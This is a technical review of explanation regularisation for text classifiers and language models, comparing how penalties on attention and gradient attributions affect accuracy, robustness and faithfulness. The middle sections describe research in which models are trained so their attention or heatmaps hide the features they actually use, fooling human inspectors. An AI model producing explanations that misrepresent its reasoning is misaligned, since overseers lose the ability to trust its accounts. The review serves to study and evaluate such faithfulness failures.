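Training a network requires the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. The model computes its attention weights during the forward pass, so the usual backward pass also computes how each parameter affects them. A gradient attribution is already a slope, so penalising it requires differentiating a second time to find how that slope changes with each parameter.

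A model with one parameter, *w*, and output *w* × *x*² has a slope of 2*wx* with respect to its input, *x*. When *w* = 2 and *x* = 3, this slope is 12, and it changes by 2*x* = 6 for each unit of *w*. If the penalty is the slope squared, training requires both numbers, because the penalty changes at a rate of 2 × 12 × 6 = 144 as *w* changes.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe the usual procedure. The software records the first backward pass as if it were part of the network, then runs a second backward pass through the record. This avoids building the full table of second derivatives, which would be enormous.

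*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) counts the main operations in a training step. A simple network with *L* layers needs 2*L* − 1 without a gradient penalty and 5*L* − 2 with one, so a 12-layer network needs 58 instead of 23, or about 2.5 times as many. This is a rough guide for transformers, because their layers are more complicated than the ones Etmann analysed. Joshi and colleagues used input-times-gradient because integrated gradients would repeat the work at every point on its path.

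Attention penalties avoid all this and remain popular for detecting hate speech. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses the task loss plus the squared error between one head's attention and the human marks. *X-MuTeST* (2026) uses a weighted average of the task loss and a penalty that grows as the attention on marked words shrinks.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

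Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird-Base, a BERT-type encoder that can read up to 4,096 tokens. They used three random seeds per setting and set λ to 1. For sentiment, they trained the model on film-review sentences from SST and also tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and Movies, a set of long film reviews. For the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, they trained it on e-SNLI and also tested it on MNLI, which has sentence pairs from other sources.

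The table shows averages and standard deviations, in per cent for the reviews and as F1 out of 100 for the sentence pairs.

| Attribution and penalty | SST (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (in-domain) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Input × gradient, squared | 94.3 ± 0.1 | 90.6 ± 0.8 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 90.0 ± 5.6 | 79.0 ± 1.0 | 54.2 ± 2.7 |
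| Input × gradient, absolute | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Input × gradient, ranking | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| Attention, absolute | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| Attention, ranking | 94.9 ± 0.4 | 91.5 ± 0.0 | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 95.5 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 0.1 | 50.7 ± 2.6 |

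With input-times-gradient and absolute error, accuracy stayed at 94% on SST but rose by 2.5 points on Yelp and 5.7 on Movies. The ranking penalty produced the largest gain on MNLI, 9 points, but lowered accuracy on Movies by 5. SST accuracy alone would not have distinguished these two models. Joshi and colleagues describe in-domain performance as unaffected, although the gradient penalties in the table also raised F1 on e-SNLI by almost 3 points.

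ER-TEST suggests that absolute error suits sentiment because it is neither too strict nor too lax about how important each word should be. This is hard to reconcile with the MNLI results, where the laxest penalty did best. Because the best penalty differed between the two tasks, a developer would have to test several, preferably on data from outside the training source.

#### Three runs are very few

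The ordinary models' standard deviation on Movies is 6.8 points, which is larger than the 5.7-point gain. Runs of 94.0%, 93.5% and 82.0%, for example, would produce the reported average and spread. If those were the scores, one bad run would account for most of the improvement, and the penalty might help mainly by preventing such runs.

Joshi and colleagues report that the out-of-domain gains from absolute error are significant under Welch's t-test, with a threshold of 0.05. But applying that test to their published averages and standard deviations gives a *p*-value of about 0.14 for Movies and 0.12 for Yelp. The MNLI gain from the ranking penalty is better supported, with a *p*-value of about 0.03.

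The attention results are more consistent. Joshi and colleagues tried six penalties on attention, and all six beat the ordinary models on all four out-of-domain datasets. These 24 comparisons are not independent, however, because all comparisons on a task use the same three ordinary models.

Huber loss, another of the six, gives an idea of how much the results can vary. It behaves like squared error for small mismatches and like absolute error for large ones. With ER-TEST's settings and attributions between 0 and 1, the mismatch is never large enough to reach the absolute-error range, so Huber loss is half the squared error, and using it is equivalent to halving λ. Yet with attributions from a separately trained model, Yelp accuracy was 82.3% with squared error and 89.9% with Huber loss. Either halving λ has a large effect or much of the difference is chance.

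That separately trained model was also the least successful source of attributions. In the worst case, Movies accuracy fell to 74.7%. Joshi and colleagues suspect this happened because they had not trained the model to be faithful, which would have taken too much computation.

### Edited and artificial sentences

A model can do well on a new dataset and still depend on shortcuts. Contrast sets check for this with small edits that change a text's meaning. A model passes only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly.

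On edited IMDb reviews, the pass rate was 73.9% for ordinary models and 81.5% for those trained with input-times-gradient and absolute error. Attention with absolute error did about as well, while the ranking penalty on gradients lowered the rate to 69.7%. For sentence pairs, the ranking penalty raised accuracy on the edited versions from 43.7% to 52.8%, but the model got no better at telling the versions of a pair apart, with the pass rate going from 16.8% to 16.2%.

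Joshi and colleagues also used artificial sentences that each test one ability. The results with input-times-gradient and absolute error were uneven:

| Test | Failures without ER | Failures with ER |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: negative sentence made positive | 59.7% | 37.5% |
| Sentiment: positive sentence made negative, with distracting text | 32.2% | 35.0% |
| Sentence pairs: second sentence negated | 50.9% | 9.8% |
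| Sentence pairs: word replaced by its opposite | 71.7% | 84.6% |

The result in the third row is less certain than it looks, because the ordinary models' failure rate there had a standard deviation of 32 points. Across all the tests, models trained with the ranking penalty had the best average among the gradient-based models. That average rescales each test by the range of its results, so a test on which every model fails about 1% of the time can count as much as one with failure rates of 40% to 60%.

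### Word lists instead of individual marks

Marking thousands of sentences by hand is expensive. For sentiment analysis, Joshi and colleagues combined two existing lists of positive and negative words, with about 170,000 entries in total, and marked every listed word automatically. At least one listed word appeared in 93% of the SST training sentences.

With input-times-gradient and absolute error, the word list did about as well as individual marks. Accuracy on Yelp was 94.1% with the list and 94.6% with individual marks, and accuracy on Movies was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with individual marks. The pass rate on edited reviews was 83.5% with the list and 81.5% with individual marks. A general list may have an advantage on unfamiliar data because it isn't tied to the wording of SST.

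On the artificial sentences, only one of the models trained on word lists, the one using attention with absolute error, failed less often on average than the ordinary models. A list assigns each word a fixed role, so it can't show that "not" reverses "superb" in one sentence, or that "thin" is a complaint about a plot but not about a phone.

Earlier results with a smaller word list were also modest. Huang, Zhu and colleagues marked only SST's most strongly positive and negative words, which left 43% of the training sentences with no marked words. When they trained a small convolutional network with a penalty based on integrated gradients, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 84.8%.

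#### Words to ignore

A list can also name words that should not matter. Hate-speech classifiers often react to words such as "Muslim" or "gay" regardless of the sentence's meaning. Joshi and colleagues marked these words as unimportant and all others as important. They then measured how far each group's false-alarm rate differed from the overall rate, with a smaller difference indicating a fairer classifier.

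| Penalty on input × gradient | White-supremacist forum (in-domain) | Tweets | Posts on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Squared | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Absolute | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Ranking | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Only the ranking penalty reduced the bias, and on the Gab posts it also raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%. The two other penalties in the table made the bias worse on all three datasets, as did the two not shown in the table. This is probably because these penalties also push the importance of every other word, including "the" and "of", as high as possible. The ranking penalty requires only that the group names score lower than the other words, which is much closer to what the developer wants.

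### How many sentences need marks

Ross and colleagues had already found that marking a small part of the training data can change the rule a network learns. In a toy image task, this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some marked images.

Joshi and colleagues varied the share of SST sentences with human-marked words, using input-times-gradient and absolute error. They chose the sentences at random or picked those where an ordinary model's top-scoring words had the lowest attributions, a sign that no word stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

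| Share of sentences marked | Yelp: random / chosen | Movies: random / chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| 5% | 93.4 / 94.3 | 92.4 / 96.5 |
| 15% | 90.8 / 94.0 | 86.2 / 95.3 |
| 50% | 91.9 / 92.7 | 89.8 / 93.5 |
| 100% | 94.6 | 95.5 |

Training with marked words in about 350 well-chosen sentences (5%) seems to have worked as well as training with marks on all of them. But accuracy fell as the share rose to 50%, then recovered at 100%. Joshi and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't explain it. More marks should not make a model worse and then better, so the pattern is a reason to doubt the 5% result too. On the artificial sentences, no share below 100% beat the ordinary models.

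ER-TEST ensured that at least a third of the sentences in each training batch had human-marked words. When only 5% of the training data was marked, the same few hundred sentences therefore appeared repeatedly. A developer who marks 5% of the data and shuffles it normally may see a much smaller effect.

### Marks compared with extra labels

An annotator could use the time spent marking words to label new sentences instead. Joshi and colleagues timed 178 paid online workers on 200 SST sentences. Labelling a sentence took 141 seconds on average, marking the important words took 110, and doing both took 263. Marking was the quickest partly because the workers already had the correct label, so these times apply to a developer who wants to add marks to labelled data.

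Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, ER-TEST calculated how many more sentences people could label, or mark words in, within each time budget, and drew that many from SST's existing annotations. Half an hour would be enough to mark words in 16 sentences or label 13 new ones. ER-TEST reports that, on average, 30 minutes of marking improved the model about as much as 24 hours of labelling.

On edited IMDb reviews, 30 minutes of marking and 24 hours of labelling look equivalent because neither made a measurable difference. The pass rate was 71.8% with no extra annotation, 72.2% after the marking and 71.6% after the labelling, while the starting models had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Only 48 hours of annotation produced a clear rise, to 77.1% with extra labels and 78.7% with labels and marks together.

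The experiment can't show what 48 hours of marking alone would achieve, because marking all 1,000 starting sentences would take only about 31 hours. The published results for 24 and 48 hours are also identical. When annotation time is short, the case for marking words over labelling new sentences is therefore plausible but weak. With a couple of days available, labelling new sentences is the safer choice.

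### Disagreement and model size

Annotators do not always mark the same words. In the timing study, their agreement (where 1 means identical marks) was 0.78 when they were given the correct label and 0.66 when they also had to choose the label. Squared and absolute error treat each disputed word as either important or unimportant. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) retrains two attention-based hate-speech methods with both binary and soft marks. Soft marks can record, for example, that two out of three annotators chose a word.

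BigBird-Base dates from 2020 and has roughly 130 million parameters, while models now used as small language models have 7 billion or more. It was also weak at one of the two main tasks. The ordinary models had an F1 of 46 on MNLI, and guessing among three equally common labels gives about 33. That left more room for human marks to help than there would be in a model that already handles unfamiliar sentence pairs well.

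*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes mixed results in later work on BERT-type models, and higher accuracy does not in itself prove that a model has started to rely on the marked words. Model size is no longer a technical obstacle, however. Fel and colleagues used attribution penalties to make language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters flatter users less, and the models kept their general abilities. The researchers penalised reliance on a concept inside the model instead of comparing attributions with marked words, so their result does not show whether human rationales would help a model of that size.

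## Whether explanation regularisation changes what a model relies on

Explanation regularisation (ER) penalises a model when its attributions differ from human rationales. Training can lower this penalty by making the model depend more on the words people marked, or by changing the attributions without changing how the model makes decisions. In the second case, the attributions look more like human rationales but become less faithful.

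Suppose a film-review classifier has a single attention head and has learned to depend mostly on "but". Annotators marked only "superb". Each word contributes its attention weight times its value to the output:

| Word | Before ER: weight × value | After ER: weight × value |
|---|---|---|
| but | 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.80 | 0.1 × 8.00 = 0.80 |
| superb | 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| Output | 0.89 | 0.89 |

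After training, "superb" has 90% of the attention weight, in line with the human marks. However, the word "but" still contributes 90% of the output, and the prediction is the same.

### Taking attention away from words the model needs

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced this effect on purpose. They picked words that a classifier needed and penalised attention to them:

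penalty = −λ × ln(1 − total attention weight on the banned words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if half the weight falls on these words and 0.01 if 1% does.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a useful clue, and the banned words were those that reveal gender. In another task, each film review came with a random sentence from Wikipedia and every word of the review was banned, so a model that really ignored the banned words could only guess.

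| Task and model | Accuracy with banned words removed or masked | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on banned words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 50.3% → under 0.01% |
| Review plus distractor, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 96.2% → under 0.001% |
| Review plus distractor, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 77.7% → 0.07% |
| Review plus distractor, word embeddings only | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 48.4% → 8.7% |

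BERT kept almost all of its accuracy even though every attention head put almost no weight on the review. The two simpler models, which have far fewer parameters than current language models, lost accuracy on this task. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models had too few parameters to circumvent the penalty.

How a model kept using words that it gave little attention depended on its architecture. On a task that required identifying gender from pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training. A BiLSTM, which can copy information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer, still got over 99% of the answers right. A model that attends directly to word embeddings can't copy information, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead learned much longer embedding vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small attention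 weights.

Three graduate students then looked at heatmaps for the surgeon task. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw the manipulated attention, although the model still used gender.

The penalty in explanation regularisation (ER) is much like the one Pruthi and colleagues used, but they penalised attention to words the model needed for its task. Human rationales usually contain informative words, so under ER a model may learn to rely on those words just as easily as it learns to produce explanations that misrepresent what it relies on. The experiment shows that such a penalty can lead to misleading explanations, but it doesn't show that ordinary ER does so.

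### Flattening a gradient

Penalties on gradients have a similar loophole. Training can flatten the gradient around real inputs without changing any prediction on real text. Let *x* be 1 if a review contains "but" and 0 if it doesn't, and compare two models:

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*g*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

Both models output 0 without the word "but" and 1 with it. The slope of *f* is 1 everywhere, while the slope of *g* is 6*x* − 6*x*², which is 0 at both *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The gradient and input-times-gradient therefore give "but" a score of 0 in *g*, although the word decides the output in both models. Integrated gradients, starting from 0, gives it a score of 1 in both, as completeness requires.

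Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that something like this works on large image classifiers. They fine-tuned three networks with a penalty on their heatmaps. One version of the penalty lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest in Grad-CAM, a method that combines gradients with the activity of a late layer. It succeeded on 98.3% of test images for DenseNet121, and accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 73.1%.

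Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed how much the network relied on those pixels by altering the images piece by piece. Altering regions in the order ranked by the original heatmaps damaged both networks' predictions almost equally, so the fine-tuned network still relied on much the same regions. Following the ranking from the fine-tuned network's heatmaps did less damage than altering regions in random order.

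Fooling one attribution method sometimes fooled another. Training DenseNet121 to fool layer-wise relevance propagation also changed the Grad-CAM explanations on 62.3% of images, but training it to fool Grad-CAM changed the relevance scores on only 1.9%. A second attribution method is therefore a useful but imperfect check on the first. If only the first method's explanations change, there is reason to suspect that the model still relies on the same features, but this may also be true when both change.

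Methods that combine gradients from many points were harder to manipulate. To get a convincing false heatmap from SmoothGrad, Heo and colleagues had to sacrifice about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy (how often the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels). This is a reason to penalise integrated gradients, but doing so adds a lot of computation to training.

### Penalising one attribution and measuring the others

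Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for the problem in ordinary ER. Like Joshi and colleagues in ER-TEST, they used BigBird-Base, absolute error and SST film-review sentences, but they trained each version 15 times instead of three. They applied the penalty to one of three attributions: attention in the top layer, attention rollout or input-times-gradient.

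They then measured how well several attributions matched human rationales, including two, ALTI and DecompX, that no penalty had used. ALTI tracks how each layer mixes the tokens. DecompX splits the model's internal numbers into a share for each token and follows those shares through the layers. The score is AUC, the chance that a word marked in the human rationale ranks above an unmarked one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

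The table shows these scores on SST, with the penalised attribution in bold. The last two columns give F1 on SST and average F1 on four other review datasets (Movies, Yelp, IMDb and Amazon). "Forced" means training had to bring the penalty close to the lowest value they could reach.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1, in-domain | F1, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
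| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Attention, forced | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, forced | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
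| Input × gradient, forced | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Penalising attention raised attention's own score by 43 points. The scores for rollout, input-times-gradient and DecompX didn't change, and ALTI's rose by 5.5 points. When Ferreira and colleagues checked each layer, only the top layer's attention had moved closer to the human marks. They interpret this to mean that the model kept using unmarked words in the lower layers, where the penalty didn't apply. Top-layer attention can't show this because the lower layers have already mixed information from different words.

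The penalties on rollout and input-times-gradient barely changed even the attributions they were meant to change. Both methods depend on the whole network, so penalties on them are harder to satisfy with a local adjustment. Ferreira and colleagues also chose their settings by classification performance, so the penalty stayed high whenever lowering it would have reduced accuracy.

#### Why accuracy rose anyway

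Out-of-domain F1 still rose slightly with all three penalties, so greater reliance on the marked words is unlikely to be the reason. The gains were also much smaller than in ER-TEST. On the Movies reviews, F1 rose by 0.1 points with a penalty on input-times-gradient and by 2.1 with one on attention, while ER-TEST found accuracy gains of 5.7 and 6.4 points. Welch's t-test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.12 for the 2.1-point gain on Movies and about 0.03 for a 0.7-point gain on Yelp.

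Ferreira and colleagues found that a few poor runs among the models trained without a penalty accounted for much of the difference. On Movies, the standard deviation was 4.4 points without a penalty and 2.4 with a penalty on attention. ER may therefore help partly by making bad runs less likely, which was already a plausible reading of the ER-TEST results.

If so, the content of the human marks might not matter much. Penalising attributions that differ from randomly chosen marks would test this. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, ran a similar control for a method that needs no human marks. They penalised the quarter of tokens with the largest attributions in each text, on the theory that these often include shortcuts. Moving from reviews to tweets lowered F1 by 24.4 points with this method and by 26.1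 with randomly chosen tokens. This difference is about as large as the spread between runs, so it is only weak evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The method also has no way to separate shortcuts from good reasons, so it might well penalise "superb" in "The acting is superb".

#### Forcing the model to comply

Penalising rollout changed the other attributions once training had to satisfy the penalty almost completely. DecompX rose from 58.5 to 76.9 and input-times-gradient from 50.7 to 67.6. This is the best evidence that ER can make a model rely more on marked words, but F1 fell by about 3 points on SST and 2 points elsewhere. Penalising input-times-gradient lowered F1 further, and the average on Movies fell from 91.0 to 75.8. Forcing attention to satisfy the penalty produced a nearly perfect heatmap without lowering F1 on SST, but attributions other than attention and ALTI barely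 changed.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on marked words doesn't seem to cause the out-of-domain gains. But the forced models are an extreme case, because they had to treat almost every unmarked word as irrelevant, and some of those words are probably informative. A moderate shift might still help, and Ferreira and colleagues leave open how large a shift would be best.

They also tried to predict which models would do well on unfamiliar reviews. Neither F1 on SST nor agreement with human rationales predicted this, even when they measured the agreement on the unfamiliar reviews. Harkare and colleagues got a similarly disappointing result with integrated gradients. They measured how much attributions changed between two sources of text, and the correlation between this change and the loss in F1 was 0.21 in one version and 0.007 in another.

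These results all come from one model and one task, and an automatic rule derived the SST rationales from people's ratings of phrases. The comparison also assumes that the attribution methods not used in the penalty are reasonably faithful. If ALTI and DecompX both missed a real change in the model, the model would appear unchanged.

### Four small models and 14 tasks

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) is a broader study. It penalised last-layer attention in two encoders, BERT and ModernBERT, and two decoder-only models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with 110 to 160 million parameters. It used 14 task versions from six datasets, including sentiment, hate speech, sentence pairs and finding names, and trained every version three times. The penalty didn't lengthen training.

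| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Share of these gains that were consistent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

A gain counts as consistent if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero, and a loss if the interval lies entirely below. Of the 56 combinations of model and task, 10 showed consistent gains and six showed consistent losses, with at least one loss for each model. These intervals are rough, as Kamp and colleagues acknowledge, because each version was run only three times.

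The clearest success was BERT on argument mining, which here means deciding whether a sentence about a topic such as the minimum wage makes an argument. F1 rose by 1% on topics that also appeared in training and by 14% on new topics, from 0.69 to about 0.79, which is close to the 0.82 on familiar topics. But none of the other three models improved on new topics, and Pythia got 7% worse on average.

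ModernBERT had the largest gain, 22% on hate speech, but it started from an F1 of only 0.50 and still finished below an ordinary BERT, which scored 0.66.

#### Do the marked words suffice?

Kamp and colleagues expected explanation regularisation to help most when the marked words were nearly enough to give the right answer. They measured this by sufficiency, using the probability of the correct label instead of the model's original prediction. Sufficiency didn't predict which tasks would benefit. Its correlation with the benefit was −0.49 for BERT, which was in the expected direction but far from significant with six datasets, and weak or absent for the other models.

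For individual texts, they often found the opposite of what they expected. The models were right more often when removing the unmarked words most reduced the probability of the correct label. This is partly arithmetic. If that probability falls by more than 0.5, it must have started above 0.5, so the model's prediction on the full text was correct.

Their appendix has a more useful result for the question of reliance. After ER, sufficiency, which measures the effect of removing everything except the marked words, was further from zero, more variable, or both. If BERT and Pythia had learned to depend on those words, it should have moved closer to zero. This test uses ablation instead of a second attribution method, so it supports Ferreira and colleagues' conclusion in a different way, although it has ablation's usual problem of giving models unfamiliar inputs.

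Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways to combine marks from several annotators on the hate-speech data. Using words that any annotator marked mostly worked better than using only words that all of them marked. ModernBERT gained 22% with any annotator's marks and 14% with unanimous marks, while Pythia gained 7% and 3%. They take this as a reason to keep words that annotators disagreed on.

But the ordinary models, which never saw the marks, happened to start lower in the first comparison, at 0.50 against 0.55 for ModernBERT. Applying the gains gives ModernBERT final scores of about 0.61 with any annotator's marks and 0.62 with agreed marks, and gives Pythia 0.62 and 0.64. The advantage in these two models therefore seems to come from weaker starting points.

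### Decoder models above a billion parameters

Several methods from 2026 still guide only an encoder's last layer. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) does this for a document retrieval model and describes the result as more transparent and faithful. *X-MuTeST* calculates attention from the encoder's final representations and trains it on marks for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English. Given what happened when Ferreira and colleagues penalised the top layer, closer agreement with the marks is poor evidence of faithfulness in either case.

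Published experiments on larger decoder models are scarce. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, used models with 1.1, 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. People wrote a few examples of which words cause which others, and another language model then marked the rest of the data. The penalty uses attention averaged over every head in every layer:

penalty = max(0, α − average weight on marked words / average weight on other words)

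If marked words have an average attention weight of 0.01, other words average 0.05 and α is 0.3, the ratio is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.1. In the tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, α ranged from 0.05 to 0.3, a mild requirement that marked words could meet with less attention on average than the others. Attention sinks may explain these low values, since they raise the average for unmarked words.

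Han and colleagues tested the method on an invented task, predicting disease risk from a list of attributes. In the training data, an irrelevant attribute such as clothing size was correlated with a real cause such as weight. Only one of the two test sets kept this correlation. The researchers also used seven tests of school mathematics and reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, without and with the penalty.

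| Model | Pattern kept | Pattern broken | Mathematics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 69.9 / 75.0 | 45.9 / 53.3 | 20.0 / 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75.4 / 81.7 | 59.4 / 70.2 | 62.5 / 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84.4 / 86.4 | 72.2 / 81.8 | 79.0 / 80.1 |

The largest improvement they report for Llama is from 64.5% to 90.5%, in the version with a medium amount of training data. But without the penalty, the same model scored 86.3% with less data and 88.3% with more, so 64.5% looks like an unusually bad run. The gain averages about 4 points in the other three versions.

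Even so, cases that break the pattern are a better test of reliance than any heatmap, because a model that still used clothing size would get them wrong, whatever its attention looked like. The penalty also covers all layers, which leaves fewer places for the workaround that Ferreira and colleagues found. The gains on ordinary mathematics and reasoning were only 1 to 3 points, and those tests don't show which words the models used.

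Han and colleagues didn't try models above 10 billion parameters because of limited resources. Kamp and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues that regularised attention in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but it aimed to make attention a better explanation. I found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses human rationales to penalise one attribution in a decoder model of this size and then checks whether the other attributions change.

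## Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Suppose a film-review classifier relies on the word "but" when it labels a review positive, then writes that it did so because of the praise for the acting. Explanation regularisation (ER) would train the classifier with human annotations that mark "acting" and "superb" as important, to try to stop it relying on "but". Faithfulness training would teach it to give "but" as its reason, without changing how it classifies reviews.

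The two aims suit different situations. A developer who already knows that the model uses the wrong words wants to change the model, although ER can change the attributions without changing what the model uses. Someone who doesn't know what the model uses first needs an accurate account of its reasons, even if those reasons are bad.

Training a model to explain itself faithfully requires different data from training it to match human rationales, which stay the same whichever model trains on them. Data for faithful explanations has to come from tests on the particular model, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and training may change those reasons. In practice, researchers train on something they can measure, such as attributions or the effect of hiding a word.

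### Matching the explanation to the answer

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had a model answer multiple-choice questions and then explain its answers. They computed attributions, which estimate how much each word of a question contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed, to measure how well the two sets of attributions agreed.

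Suppose a model's answer depends most on the word "superb", followed by "acting", "thin" and "plot". If its explanation depends on the same words in the order "superb", "acting", "plot", "thin", the rank correlation between the two orders is 0.8. If the explanation's order is "thin", "plot", "superb", "acting", the correlation is −0.6.

The model wrote five explanations for each question. Admoni and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the explanation with the highest correlation more likely relative to the one with the lowest. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and computed attributions with either LIME or a 25-step form of integrated gradients (IG). The table shows the average correlation and percentage accuracy before and after training. ECQA contains common-sense questions, and ARC-Easy contains school science questions.

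| Model and questions | Correlation, LIME | Accuracy | Correlation, IG | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ECQA | 0.182 → 0.206 | 70.3 → 69.7 | 0.425 → 0.437 | 67.0 → 67.7 |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 → 0.149 | 87.7 → 86.8 | 0.456 → 0.471 | 84.3 → 84.8 |
| Llama 3B, ECQA | 0.225 → 0.247 | 67.1 → 66.1 | 0.367 → 0.419 | 62.4 → 63.0 |
| Llama 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 → 0.232 | 81.6 → 81.0 | 0.432 → 0.462 | 80.2 → 79.3 |

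The correlation rose every time, but not by much. Admoni and colleagues emphasise larger percentage gains for the worst of the five explanations, including 92.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy. That score rose from −0.019 to 0.018, and a percentage change from a negative number means little.

Choosing the best of several explanations made far more difference than training. Before training, the best of the larger model's five explanations on ECQA had an average LIME correlation of 0.313, compared with 0.206 for a typical explanation after training. Some of that advantage is probably luck, since LIME's scores are noisy and the best of five noisy scores tends to be too high. The same noise would affect the training pairs.

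Accuracy hardly changed on the kind of question used in training, but it fell on some other kinds. After training on ECQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CODAH, another common-sense test, fell from 81.3% to 77.7%. That difference is 10 questions out of 278, so it may be chance, but the same model also lost 2 to 3 percentage points on harder science questions.

#### Does the gain survive another attribution method?

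The improvement from training with one attribution method does not seem to carry over to another. When Admoni and colleagues trained models with IG and tested them with LIME, the correlation changed by at most 0.005. They argue that training did not exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity, which they had not optimised, also rose. But they computed cosine similarity from the same attributions, so it is not an independent check.

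LIME and IG often disagreed about which explanations were good. They chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would match just as often, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. The choice of attribution method therefore heavily affected whether an explanation was used as a good or bad example in training.

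A further test combined the original model's answers with the trained model's explanations. For the larger model on ECQA, the LIME correlation was 0.202, so most of the gain remained. For the smaller model it was 0.227, almost the same as before training. The smaller model had become better at explaining its own new answers, but not the original model's answers.

The method also produced no useful improvement on Qwen2.5-7B. The lowest correlation rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, while the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. Training only on the best explanations, without the rejected ones, lowered the larger Llama model's average on ECQA from 0.182 to 0.107.

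Creating the training data takes most of the computation. For each question, LIME needs 500 altered versions for the answer and 500 for each of the five explanations, or 3,000 in all. The ECQA training questions therefore require about 23 million forward passes.

Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, used DPO with a different measure, how strongly an explanation supports the prediction. More than 62% of the explanations they analysed lacked this consistency, and training improved it. But consistency is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because "The acting is superb" supports a positive label even if the model relied on "but".

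### Training on the word that matters most

Ablation gives a more direct signal than comparing attributions. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka replaced each word of a text in turn with a redaction marker and measured how far the probability of the model's label fell. For training, they used the word whose redaction caused the largest fall as the correct explanation.

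They used this word to build explanations in three styles. For the text "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the important word might be "hate". In the attribution style, the model should answer "hate". In the redaction style, it should repeat the sentence with "hate" hidden. In the counterfactual style, it should change the sentence to one it would label positive, such as "I love waking up early".

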